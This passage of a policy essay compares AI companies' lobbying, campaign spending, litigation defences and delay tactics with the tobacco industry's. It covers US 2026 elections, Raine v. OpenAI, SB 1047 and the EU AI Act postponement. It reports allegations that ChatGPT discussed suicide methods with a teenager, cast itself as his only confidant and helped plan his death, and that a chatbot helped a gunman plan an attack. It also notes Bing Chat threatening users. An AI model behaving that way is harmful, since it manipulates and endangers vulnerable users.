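The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter. Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million for him, depending on the count. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network defeated a legislator whose law it disliked but didn't gain a representative who shared its views.

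By late June, "pro-safety" groups, which favoured regulation, had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, compared with $22 million by "pro-innovation" groups (Fortune, 2026). The two networks then largely avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance experts told him that the donors had realised how unpopular AI had become.

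In South Carolina's Senate race, two committees in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, the Democrat Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. The network also supported the Republican Aaron Flint, who conceded in Montana. In Florida's 25th district, it spent about $260,000 supporting the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican Scott Singer. Public First spent $857,000 supporting Singer. It also supported Pete Ricketts, who kept his Senate seat in Nebraska.

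Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its biggest candidate had lost in June, and in Sataua's tally of the closest November races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, notes that Democrats won control of Congress, so some of these candidates would probably have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that day. This is clearer evidence of public anger, but the anger was about electricity, land and water at least as much as about dangerous models.

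Some of the most striking figures combine AI and crypto. Molly White, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), found that the side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. Her later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), attributes about $170 million of the $250 million to crypto. It also explains how a super PAC can advertise a high success rate while losing competitive races. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

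Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Election results alone cannot confirm this, because the donors were also trying to influence politicians who never appeared in an ad. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might drop a bill, and no spending report would record it. A new member of Congress who received help in a safe seat may also remember the help.

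The advertisements made little attempt to persuade voters that AI is safe. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one in which Leading the Future's Republican committee promoted Chris Gober, a congressional candidate, as a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". It supported technology investment to "defeat China" but did not mention AI explicitly. The 1954 Frank Statement, by contrast, told readers that nobody had proved cigarettes caused cancer. Gober's advertisement did not dispute any science and tried to elect someone who would vote as the committee wanted. The two could have similar effects on regulation, but an advertisement that does not mention harm cannot make the evidence of harm look unsettled.

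### Hidden donors on both sides

A front group presents itself as independent or grassroots while an industry funds and directs it. Build American AI comes fairly close to this. It organises what it calls grassroots opposition to stricter rules and does not name its donors. However, its affiliation with Leading the Future is public, so voters can look up roughly whose interests it serves. The network's spending may be less open than its fundraising. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, but this has not been proven.

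Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First committees, has been less open about its donors than Leading the Future's main committee. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs. At that time, Leading the Future's main committee had named all its donors. Public First Action declined to name the donors, although it lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its first policy issue. The arrangement is common in Washington, but a group campaigning for disclosure by AI companies has less excuse for it than most.

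In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others funded opposition to AI rules (WYSU, 2026). It did not mention that it had barred the use of the money to influence federal elections. Many journalists assumed the gift would pay for election advertisements, which made Public First appear to have more to spend on elections than it did. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

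Even with this restriction, the gift can help Public First Action influence elections. A nonprofit of this type must keep its campaigning for and against candidates below about half of its spending. By paying for $20 million of other work, Anthropic lets the group spend more of its remaining money on candidates. The group had plenty of other money, as it told Axios that it had raised four times Anthropic's contribution (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Citation Needed notes that critics also argue the rules Anthropic favours would help its business. They may be right, and Anthropic's motive would then be commercial too, whatever the merits of the rules.

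Donors worried about AI safety also fund think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. Open Philanthropy published the grant, so readers of the center's work can take the funding into account. Several reports from groups with the same funder, like several endorsements of ALEC's bill, count as independent support only if the groups reached their conclusions separately. A shared funder would be evidence of a doubt campaign only if that funder also held evidence of a harm and used the think tank to obscure it. No such evidence has emerged about Moskovitz's grants or the groups promoting the right to compute.

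## Making safety the user's responsibility

When smokers sued cigarette companies for harming them, the companies argued that the smokers had chosen to smoke. *Casting blame on the tobacco victim* (Daynard and Gottlieb, 1999) reported that from the 1950s to the mid-1990s the companies had won almost every case brought by an individual. Daynard and Gottlieb, both lawyers who favoured such suits, took the argument seriously because jurors found it to be common sense.

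### How the tobacco defence worked

The companies denied that smoking had caused the plaintiff's illness while insisting that the plaintiff had always known it could. Lawyers often argue in the alternative like this, and it isn't improper. The dishonesty lay in the companies' decades of public denial outside court. Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, found a similar split in the industry's favourite phrase, "freedom of choice", which meant liberty in public relations but in court meant that smokers alone were to blame for their injuries.

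Two legal doctrines strengthened this argument. Under assumption of risk, a plaintiff who knowingly and voluntarily accepted a danger traditionally could not recover damages. Most states later replaced that rule with comparative fault, in which the jury divides responsibility by percentage. A plaintiff who is 80% at fault still collects 20% of the damages in a "pure" system, but nothing in a "modified" system, which bars recovery for plaintiffs who bear most of the fault.

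In the Cipollone case, the first in which a jury awarded damages over a smoker's death, jurors found Rose Cipollone 80% responsible for the harm caused by a cigarette company's failure to warn her. That claim failed because New Jersey law barred recovery by plaintiffs who were more than half at fault. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 on a separate claim, but an appeals court overturned the award.

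Industry lawyers held mock trials to prepare for the Cipollone case and learned that they did better when jurors thought about the smoker rather than the company. In *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth*, Risi and Proctor quote a document in which the lawyers concluded, "The well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff". Risi and Proctor also compared 318 closing arguments from 159 Florida trials held between 2008 and 2016. Smokers' lawyers used the word "customer" almost 20 times as often as the companies' lawyers, who preferred words that did not connect the smoker to a seller. The companies also used testimony from smokers' families, such as a wife who had begged her husband to stop, as evidence that the smoker had known the risk.

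Addiction was the weak point in the tobacco industry's argument that smoking was a free choice. Someone in the industry wrote in a 1980 memo, "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'". Risi and Proctor attribute the memo to the Tobacco Institute, while Daynard and Gottlieb attribute it to Philip Morris. Twenty years later, the chief executive of Philip Morris was still saying that "people who want to quit smoking can quit", a remark quoted in *Tobacco and the invention of quitting*.

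Most smokers had also started as teenagers, and few knew the risk in any detail. In a 1999 survey that Daynard and Gottlieb cite, only 40% of smokers thought they had a higher than average risk of cancer. Assumption of risk normally requires knowledge of the specific danger, not a general sense that smoking is unhealthy. Jurors then learned from internal documents how much more the companies had known. In 1996 one jury found for the smoker after seeing evidence that Brown & Williamson had concealed what it knew about nicotine. Another jury that year saw no such evidence against American Tobacco and found for the company.

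### What AI companies ask of users

AI companies make users responsible for safety through terms of use, disclaimers, age limits and advice on how to use the product well. Few people read the terms of use, so forbidding fraud or self-harm there does little to prevent either. In practice, the ban lets the company close an account or cite the terms later in court.

A disclaimer is more useful when the user can act on it, for instance by checking a tax rule before filing a return. It is less convincing if the company's other statements discourage people from checking. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable" (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite poor tax advice and dangerous medical advice among the harms. If the states are right, OpenAI's marketing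 encouraged users to trust answers that its small print warned them about, which is a milder form of the tobacco contradiction.

The states also object to OpenAI's age ratings of 12 and 13 for its app, which they describe as part of a false appearance of safety. An age limit protects children only if someone checks users' ages, and the states allege that OpenAI did not take proper steps to do so. But age checks may require adults to hand over identity documents, and even a well-enforced limit of 13 would not protect 16-year-olds.

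"AI literacy" means teaching people how these systems work and where they fail. It can help a student who might otherwise trust an invented citation. It probably does much less for someone who knows that a chatbot is software and confides in it anyway. Carmakers offer a precedent. According to *Corporate practices and health*, they long resisted stricter rules by claiming that the problem was the driver, not the vehicle. Driving lessons were worthwhile, but cars still needed seat belts.

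### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, discussed methods of suicide and helped him plan his death. They call this "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

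The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The second count is weaker evidence, because it could include messages in which ChatGPT recommended a suicide helpline. The flags are more troubling because, if the count is accurate, OpenAI's software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

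In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI said that a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam Raine's death, that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also argued that, if anything could count as a cause, the causes included "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in Gizmodo, *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*). OpenAI pointed out that its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, in a passage reproduced by PC Gamer.

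The argument about cause is legitimate and could be right. Someone who was suicidal for years might have died without using ChatGPT, and no defendant could contest causation without discussing that history. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that its answer included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". Including them comes uncomfortably close to putting the plaintiff on trial, but the plaintiff's side had put the same conversations in evidence, and OpenAI said the complaint quoted them selectively. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal. The family then chose to keep only part of them sealed, which suggests the parents do not expect the fuller record to ruin their case.

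The misuse argument is much worse. A company that bans a use has foreseen it, so OpenAI can hardly call suicidal conversations unforeseeable while citing its own rule against them. The list of uses may be boilerplate, since defence lawyers tend to plead everything they might later need. Even so, a suicidal teenager can't learn from a rule against self-harm what long conversations with a chatbot might do to him, and he is very unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of breaching a contract. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

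The 100 referrals are a better defence than the terms of use, because they reached Adam during the conversations. But a warning that someone has ignored dozens of times is not working, and OpenAI could have noticed that.

After the suit, OpenAI announced controls, introduced in September 2025, that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if a child may be in distress. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it said that families' engagement had been "encouraging", without giving a figure, and promised a feature that would let adults name someone to contact if they seemed to need support. It was also developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

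These changes do not prove that OpenAI was negligent earlier. US courts generally keep juries from treating a later repair as proof of fault, since companies would otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The alerts do show that such a feature was feasible. They also differ from simply blaming parents, because they give parents information that the company has and they do not. But the tobacco trials show how a company could one day use an alert that a mother missed as evidence against her.

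The case has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy joined it with 11 other suits over ChatGPT and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. According to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Seven other groups of plaintiffs had also asked for coordination, to avoid repeating the same discovery and risking inconsistent rulings, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence of stalling. By August the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

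### Products, speech and Section 230

A jury can divide responsibility only if a court lets the claim go ahead. Product liability law covers defective products, and a conversation may not count as a product. The leading early case concerned Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life.

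In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed Garcia's claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. Commentators disagree about how much she decided. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), an advocacy page, treats the question as settled, while a legal commentary on Mondaq describes it as still open. The more cautious reading is safer, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether it would support a claim. Conway also kept the founders and Google in the case. The Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's side, says Conway found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google knew of the chatbot's harms.

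Character.AI then settled before any court ruled on the merits, which leaves other judges without a final ruling to follow.

Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, looks like a poor fit for chatbots, because ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model, not from another user as Instagram posts do. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots. That may prove right, though the lawyers who sought coordination of the ChatGPT cases in 2025 told the court there was little appellate authority on chatbot harms of any kind. Plaintiffs can also do without the "product" label to some extent, since the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligence.

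On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. With the eight suits filed in October, similar claims are now before courts in nine states. The October suits rest mainly on what OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, about safety. This makes it harder to blame the user, since parents who let a child use a chatbot because its maker called it safe did not knowingly accept the risk. In the tobacco cases, evidence of fraud weakened the personal-choice defence more than anything else did.

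### Who could have prevented the harm, and who knew?

Blaming the user is sometimes right. A fair test is to ask who could have prevented the harm with less burden, and who knew about it in time. Scholars of law and economics call the party with the lighter burden the "cheapest cost avoider". The burden has to include what a precaution takes away from everyone else, such as privacy or a useful answer.

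Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite letter about an unpaid invoice. He knows what the letter is for, and he could prevent the fraud by not sending it. The company sees a request like thousands of honest ones and could block it only by refusing them too. In this case, the terms of use are right to hold him responsible. That changes if he asks for 500 versions addressed to pensioners, or if a bank has already reported his account.

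A woman who feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026. The company said it had suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, and a judge ordered it to keep the account locked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The man remains responsible for anything he does. But once OpenAI knew, locking his account took almost no effort, and his breach of the terms would not have excused leaving it open. Unlike a smoker, the woman had not chosen to use the product.

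Mass shootings are harder to judge. In a suit over the April 2025 attack at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Whether OpenAI could have known depends largely on the gunman's chats.

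The allegations about another shooter, in Canada, are more serious. Edelson PC (2026), which also represents the Raines, says OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to notify the Canadian police and closed the shooter's account instead, and that the shooter then opened a second one. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised. If the allegation is accurate, the leaders were deciding on one case that had reached them with a recommendation, not on whether to report every alarming conversation automatically. Automatic reporting would not be sensible, because by OpenAI's own estimate more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and many false reports would send police to the homes of people who needed a doctor.

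On this test, the misuse defence in Raine resembles the tobacco defence. Adam was a minor and, by OpenAI's own account, had long been at risk, so he was poorly placed to protect himself. His parents could have acted only on what they knew. OpenAI had the flags, and could have stopped the conversations or brought in a person. Both steps carry risk, because a suicidal teenager who loses the one place where he talks may be worse off, but OpenAI was far better able to weigh that risk than Adam was.

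The public evidence does not show that OpenAI shared the knowledge and intent behind the historical campaigns. The complaint's count of 200 software-generated flags does not establish whether any employee saw them, so it is not equivalent to evidence that an executive read a study. If no employee saw the flags, OpenAI would have been careless to build an alarm that reached no one who could help. If someone read them and let the conversations continue, OpenAI's claim that the use was unforeseeable would be false.

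## Asking for more evidence and winning delay

Lawsuits like the Raines' begin only after someone has been hurt. A regulation can take effect before anyone is hurt, so companies that expect one have a reason to delay it. They can gain a great deal from the delay even if they lose the argument over the rule.

### What a delay is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much a delay can be worth. Suppose a permanent rule would cost a company $200 million a year in compliance work and lost sales, and the company discounts future costs by 8% a year because money due later counts for less. The rule's total cost in today's money is $200 million divided by 0.08, or $2.5 billion. If the rule starts two years later, the total falls to $2.5 billion divided by 1.08 squared, or about $2.14 billion. The delay saves the company about $357 million, or 14% of the cost. A $10 million lobbying campaign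 would pay for itself if it raised the chance of that delay by three percentage points.

The saving depends on costs that recur every year. If the rule instead required a single investment of $300 million, a two-year delay would save only about $43 million, because the company would still have to pay in the end.

This sum leaves out the people the rule protects. If the rule would have prevented $500 million of harm a year, the delay costs them about $890 million, far more than the company saves. If it would have prevented only $50 million a year, society is better off without it, and delay does some good. Climate policy looks like the first case. Bommasani and colleagues cite the British government's Stern Review, which put the long-term cost of failing to act at 5% of output a year, and possibly 20%, against about 1% for cutting emissions.

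A postponed rule may also never be adopted. In 2017 the European Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation that would have restricted online tracking. In a memo written before a 2019 meeting with other large technology companies, Google said it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" the proposal, according to a legal filing against the company that McCabe reported on for the New York Times. The Commission abandoned the regulation in 2025. Other obstacles contributed, and the memo is about tracking rather than AI, but it is rare written evidence that a company that also builds AI counted delay as a success.

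### Demanding proof before acting

The cigarette makers could keep calling the evidence inconclusive because they never said what evidence would be conclusive, and every study leaves some question open. They did not change their position even after a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers.

S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run his company's campaign and later broke with it. He concluded that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay" and that governments should act on what is reasonable in the circumstances. "Always" is too strong, but Green had seen how one company used the demand.

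Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote Green and argue that the same demand can go wrong in AI even when people make it sincerely. Much of the evidence about AI comes from companies that choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for instance, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

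Companies also have a legal reason not to examine their products' dangers too closely. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help an opposing lawyer. A company that follows such advice will have fewer records of danger, which leaves its regulators with less evidence.

Governments could fill these gaps by making developers register their models, assess risks, report accidents and protect whistleblowers. But these measures are also regulations, so a legislature that refuses to regulate until it has evidence will not pass them and may never get that evidence.

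Casper and colleagues' solution is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how the developer does it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to require disclosure sooner. They list 15 process rules that would produce evidence. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of them fully in place and the United States had one.

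The distinction answers most requests for delay, but Casper and colleagues understate the costs. They call the risk of imposing unneeded paperwork "practically negligible", which may be true for Google but not for a small company that has to hire a lawyer. A process rule can also be expensive in itself, such as one requiring an annual outside audit. Still, a mistaken reporting duty does far less damage than a mistaken ban and is easier to repeal.

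Their comparison with tobacco and oil is less convincing. They print three statements with the subjects blacked out and invite readers to guess which is about AI. In one, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In another, the physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In the third, from a 2024 letter, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress criticised a Californian AI bill for its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

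The three do sound alike, but the same sentence can be false about cigarettes and true about AI. By 1965 the Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer. In 2024 nobody had died in a catastrophe caused by an advanced AI model, so Lofgren was right that the risk was still hypothetical, whether or not she was right to oppose the bill. She is also a legislator, not a company. Casper and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from quotations taken out of context, but their quiz invites readers to do so.

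Critics have a better case against *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers who wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopted far-reaching rules. The article set four milestones, including a classification of AI risks and research on how much risk AI adds, but gave no way to tell when anyone had reached them. Casper and colleagues point out that a detailed classification already existed. They also found that five of the researchers had business ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. The researchers later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any. A legislator would want to know about these ties, though they don't make the argument wrong.

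### The case for waiting

Someone with no stake in an AI company could still want governments to hold back. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that, since the printing press, people have greeted new technologies with wonder, then fear, then hasty laws. Legislators have to guess where a technology is going, and agencies' rules are slow and difficult to update. Big companies are also well placed to shape detailed rules, which can then protect them from smaller rivals. He would rely on the general law of negligence, fraud and contract, which courts can apply to any product.

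AI has changed quickly enough to support part of the argument for waiting. Several proposed laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues note that by early 2025, developers were getting much of their improvement from extra computing while a model answers, which such a threshold misses, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a capable model could cost less to build. A rule written around training costs in 2023 would have needed revision within two years.

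But speed also makes waiting more dangerous. An international panel of AI experts describes an "evidence dilemma," in which early rules may prove useless and late ones may come after a sudden jump in what the models can do. As a warning, Bommasani and colleagues cite a graduate student's program that spread out of control in 1988 and hit 5 to 10% of all computers on the early internet in a day. Researchers had known about the security flaws for years, and by the time the internet was a commercial network, the flaws were too costly to remove. Dickinson worries that early laws will lock in a bad design, but an industry can also lock one in without any law.

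The tobacco cases also give reason to be wary of relying on the courts, since smokers rarely won until the companies' internal documents came out. General law works better when injured people can find out what the company knew, so even someone who accepts Dickinson's view of bans has reason to support disclosure rules.

Much of the disagreement is about "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should not depart from existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk. Bommasani and colleagues agree that policymakers should focus on marginal risk, but conclude that because evidence is lacking, governments should require developers to supply more.

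### A veto and a narrower law in California

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, after securing amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Some opponents wanted California to leave the subject to Congress.

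Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and said that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". To gather that evidence, he asked three academics to lead the work on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared nine months later. One of them was Fei-Fei Li. Casper and colleagues had listed her company among the undisclosed business ties, so a sceptic might have expected the report to recommend further delay.

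Bommasani and colleagues instead took a middle position, which they called "trust but verify". They did not endorse any particular bill, and they accepted that developers know their own technology best. But they counted modelling, expert prediction and historical comparison as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm.

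Their historical cases support this broader view of evidence. ExxonMobil's researchers had projected global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative, so anyone waiting for observed damage was ignoring good forecasts. Cigarette companies fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should require companies to disclose their findings and should also have outsiders check them, because tobacco companies had misled the public even when good evidence was available.

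They also showed how little AI companies were disclosing. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. Developers could therefore have published some of the missing evidence.

In September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who report dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law does not ban the release of dangerous models. Developers must say what part outside testers played, but they do not have to hire any.

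Opponents of SB 1047 delayed the disclosure rules by about a year. They gained much more on audits, which the bill would have required from 2026 and the new law does not require at all. Uncertainty about catastrophic risk was a fair reason to drop the ban on release, which depended on judging a danger nobody could yet measure well. But audits would have helped to measure that danger, so uncertainty was a poor reason to drop them. Their cost and the shortage of qualified auditors are better arguments against them.

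### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, with duties that were to begin in stages. Many of the strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

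Businesses had repeatedly asked for this. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), an analysis by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, quotes requests from Meta and two trade associations, CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE. Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025) describes a July 2025 open letter in which European companies made their own request.

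| Who asked | What they wanted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and Mistral | A two-year pause for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Time to comply, and simpler rules |
| CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google | A delay until at least 12 months after guidance or standards appear | Companies lacked the tools to comply |
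| DIGITALEUROPE | A delay until at least 12 months after standards appear | Time to adapt |
| Meta | A pause in applying and enforcing the Act | Time for "meaningful reforms" |

The official reason was close to the one the trade associations gave. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national governments that were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Standards matter because they turn a general duty, such as adequate accuracy, into tests that an engineer can run.

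The official reason for the delay, that compliance tools were late, was real. In November 2025 the European Commission was still promising guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that these guidelines were still in draft in July 2026, days before the original deadline. A company making hiring software could not yet read the final guidance on whether the rules covered its product. The Commission had also raised this reason before the companies sent their letter. According to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025), it said the month before that it was open to a pause if the compliance tools were late.

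Unfinished standards only partly explain the decision. Companies can comply with the Act without them, though at greater cost and with less certainty, so the EU could have kept the original date. Slaughter and May's *EU announces major digital and data simplification package* notes that the Commission had publicly insisted it would not delay the Act, and attributes the change to intense lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration. The late standards probably made it easy to defend a delay that lobbying had made harder to refuse.

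Company experts help to write European standards, so an industry could in principle slow the work and then complain that it was unfinished. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which had strong reason to report such a scheme, do not allege one. The final law also removes much of the incentive for it. The Commission had first proposed to tie the start of the duties to when standards arrived, with a delay of at most 16 months, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025). Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which gave the trade associations less than they wanted, and the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

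The delay can benefit companies even after it ends, because high-risk systems already on sale by the deadline are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. A company that has sold just one unit by then can keep selling the same model under the exemption. The postponement gives companies 12 to 16 more months to qualify products. How much the exemption helps them will depend on what counts as a significant change, since most AI products change often.

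The delay mainly benefits companies that make or use high-risk systems, many of them European manufacturers and banks. Frontier developers gained less. The companies' letter had also asked for a pause in the duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but the EU did not grant it. Providers of generative AI already on the market got four extra months to start marking its output as AI-generated.

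The public estimates of the benefits are one-sided because they leave out harm to people, such as a job applicant whom a biased system rejects in 2027. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts the administrative savings at up to €5 billion by 2029, for a package that also covers data and cybersecurity rules. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the package's savings estimates "overly simplistic" and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings.

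In the requests in the table, no company disputed that a biased hiring system can harm people. The companies argued that the rules were not ready, which is stalling but not a doubt campaign. Their aims went beyond readiness, though. Meta wanted time to change the law itself, and in February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act delay is not enough* urged legislators to secure the postponement quickly and then reopen the substance of the Act.

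### Helping to produce the evidence

A useful check on anyone who asks for more evidence is whether they help produce it. Their help should address the disputed question, and the results should be published whatever they show. Cigarette makers would have passed a check that counted any research funding, because they paid for so much research on other subjects.

Newsom passes this test because, after he vetoed a bill for lack of evidence, he commissioned a report from people he did not control and signed a law that makes companies disclose more information.

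Frontier developers have supplied evidence on some subjects. In 2024 Lofgren found little scientific evidence that AI might help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The companies have since provided much of what was missing. By June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues could cite test results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google suggesting that the companies' models were getting closer to giving such help. The companies have been less forthcoming about how their products affect users.

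DIGITALEUROPE asked for more time and, worse, asked the EU to abolish the compulsory registration of AI systems and the public databases that go with it. Registration matters most when a company decides for itself that its system is not high-risk, because without it outsiders may never learn of that decision. The Commission proposed to drop registration for those systems, but the final law kept it in a simpler form.

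Andreessen Horowitz's conduct needs the most explanation. One of its partners wants better evidence before governments act, a demanding standard from an industry that cites so little research in its own comments to US agencies. Yet the firm's founders help to fund Leading the Future, which campaigned against Alex Bores. His RAISE Act makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents, which could provide some of that evidence. The founders may object to state laws in particular rather than to disclosure. Their support for a federal law with equally strong reporting duties would be good evidence of that.

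## Overriding state and local law

A company that opposes state AI laws may want a national law instead, or it may want no law at all. Either aim can lead it to support preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules on a subject. The best way to tell the two aims apart is to look at what would replace the lower government's rules.

### How preemption works

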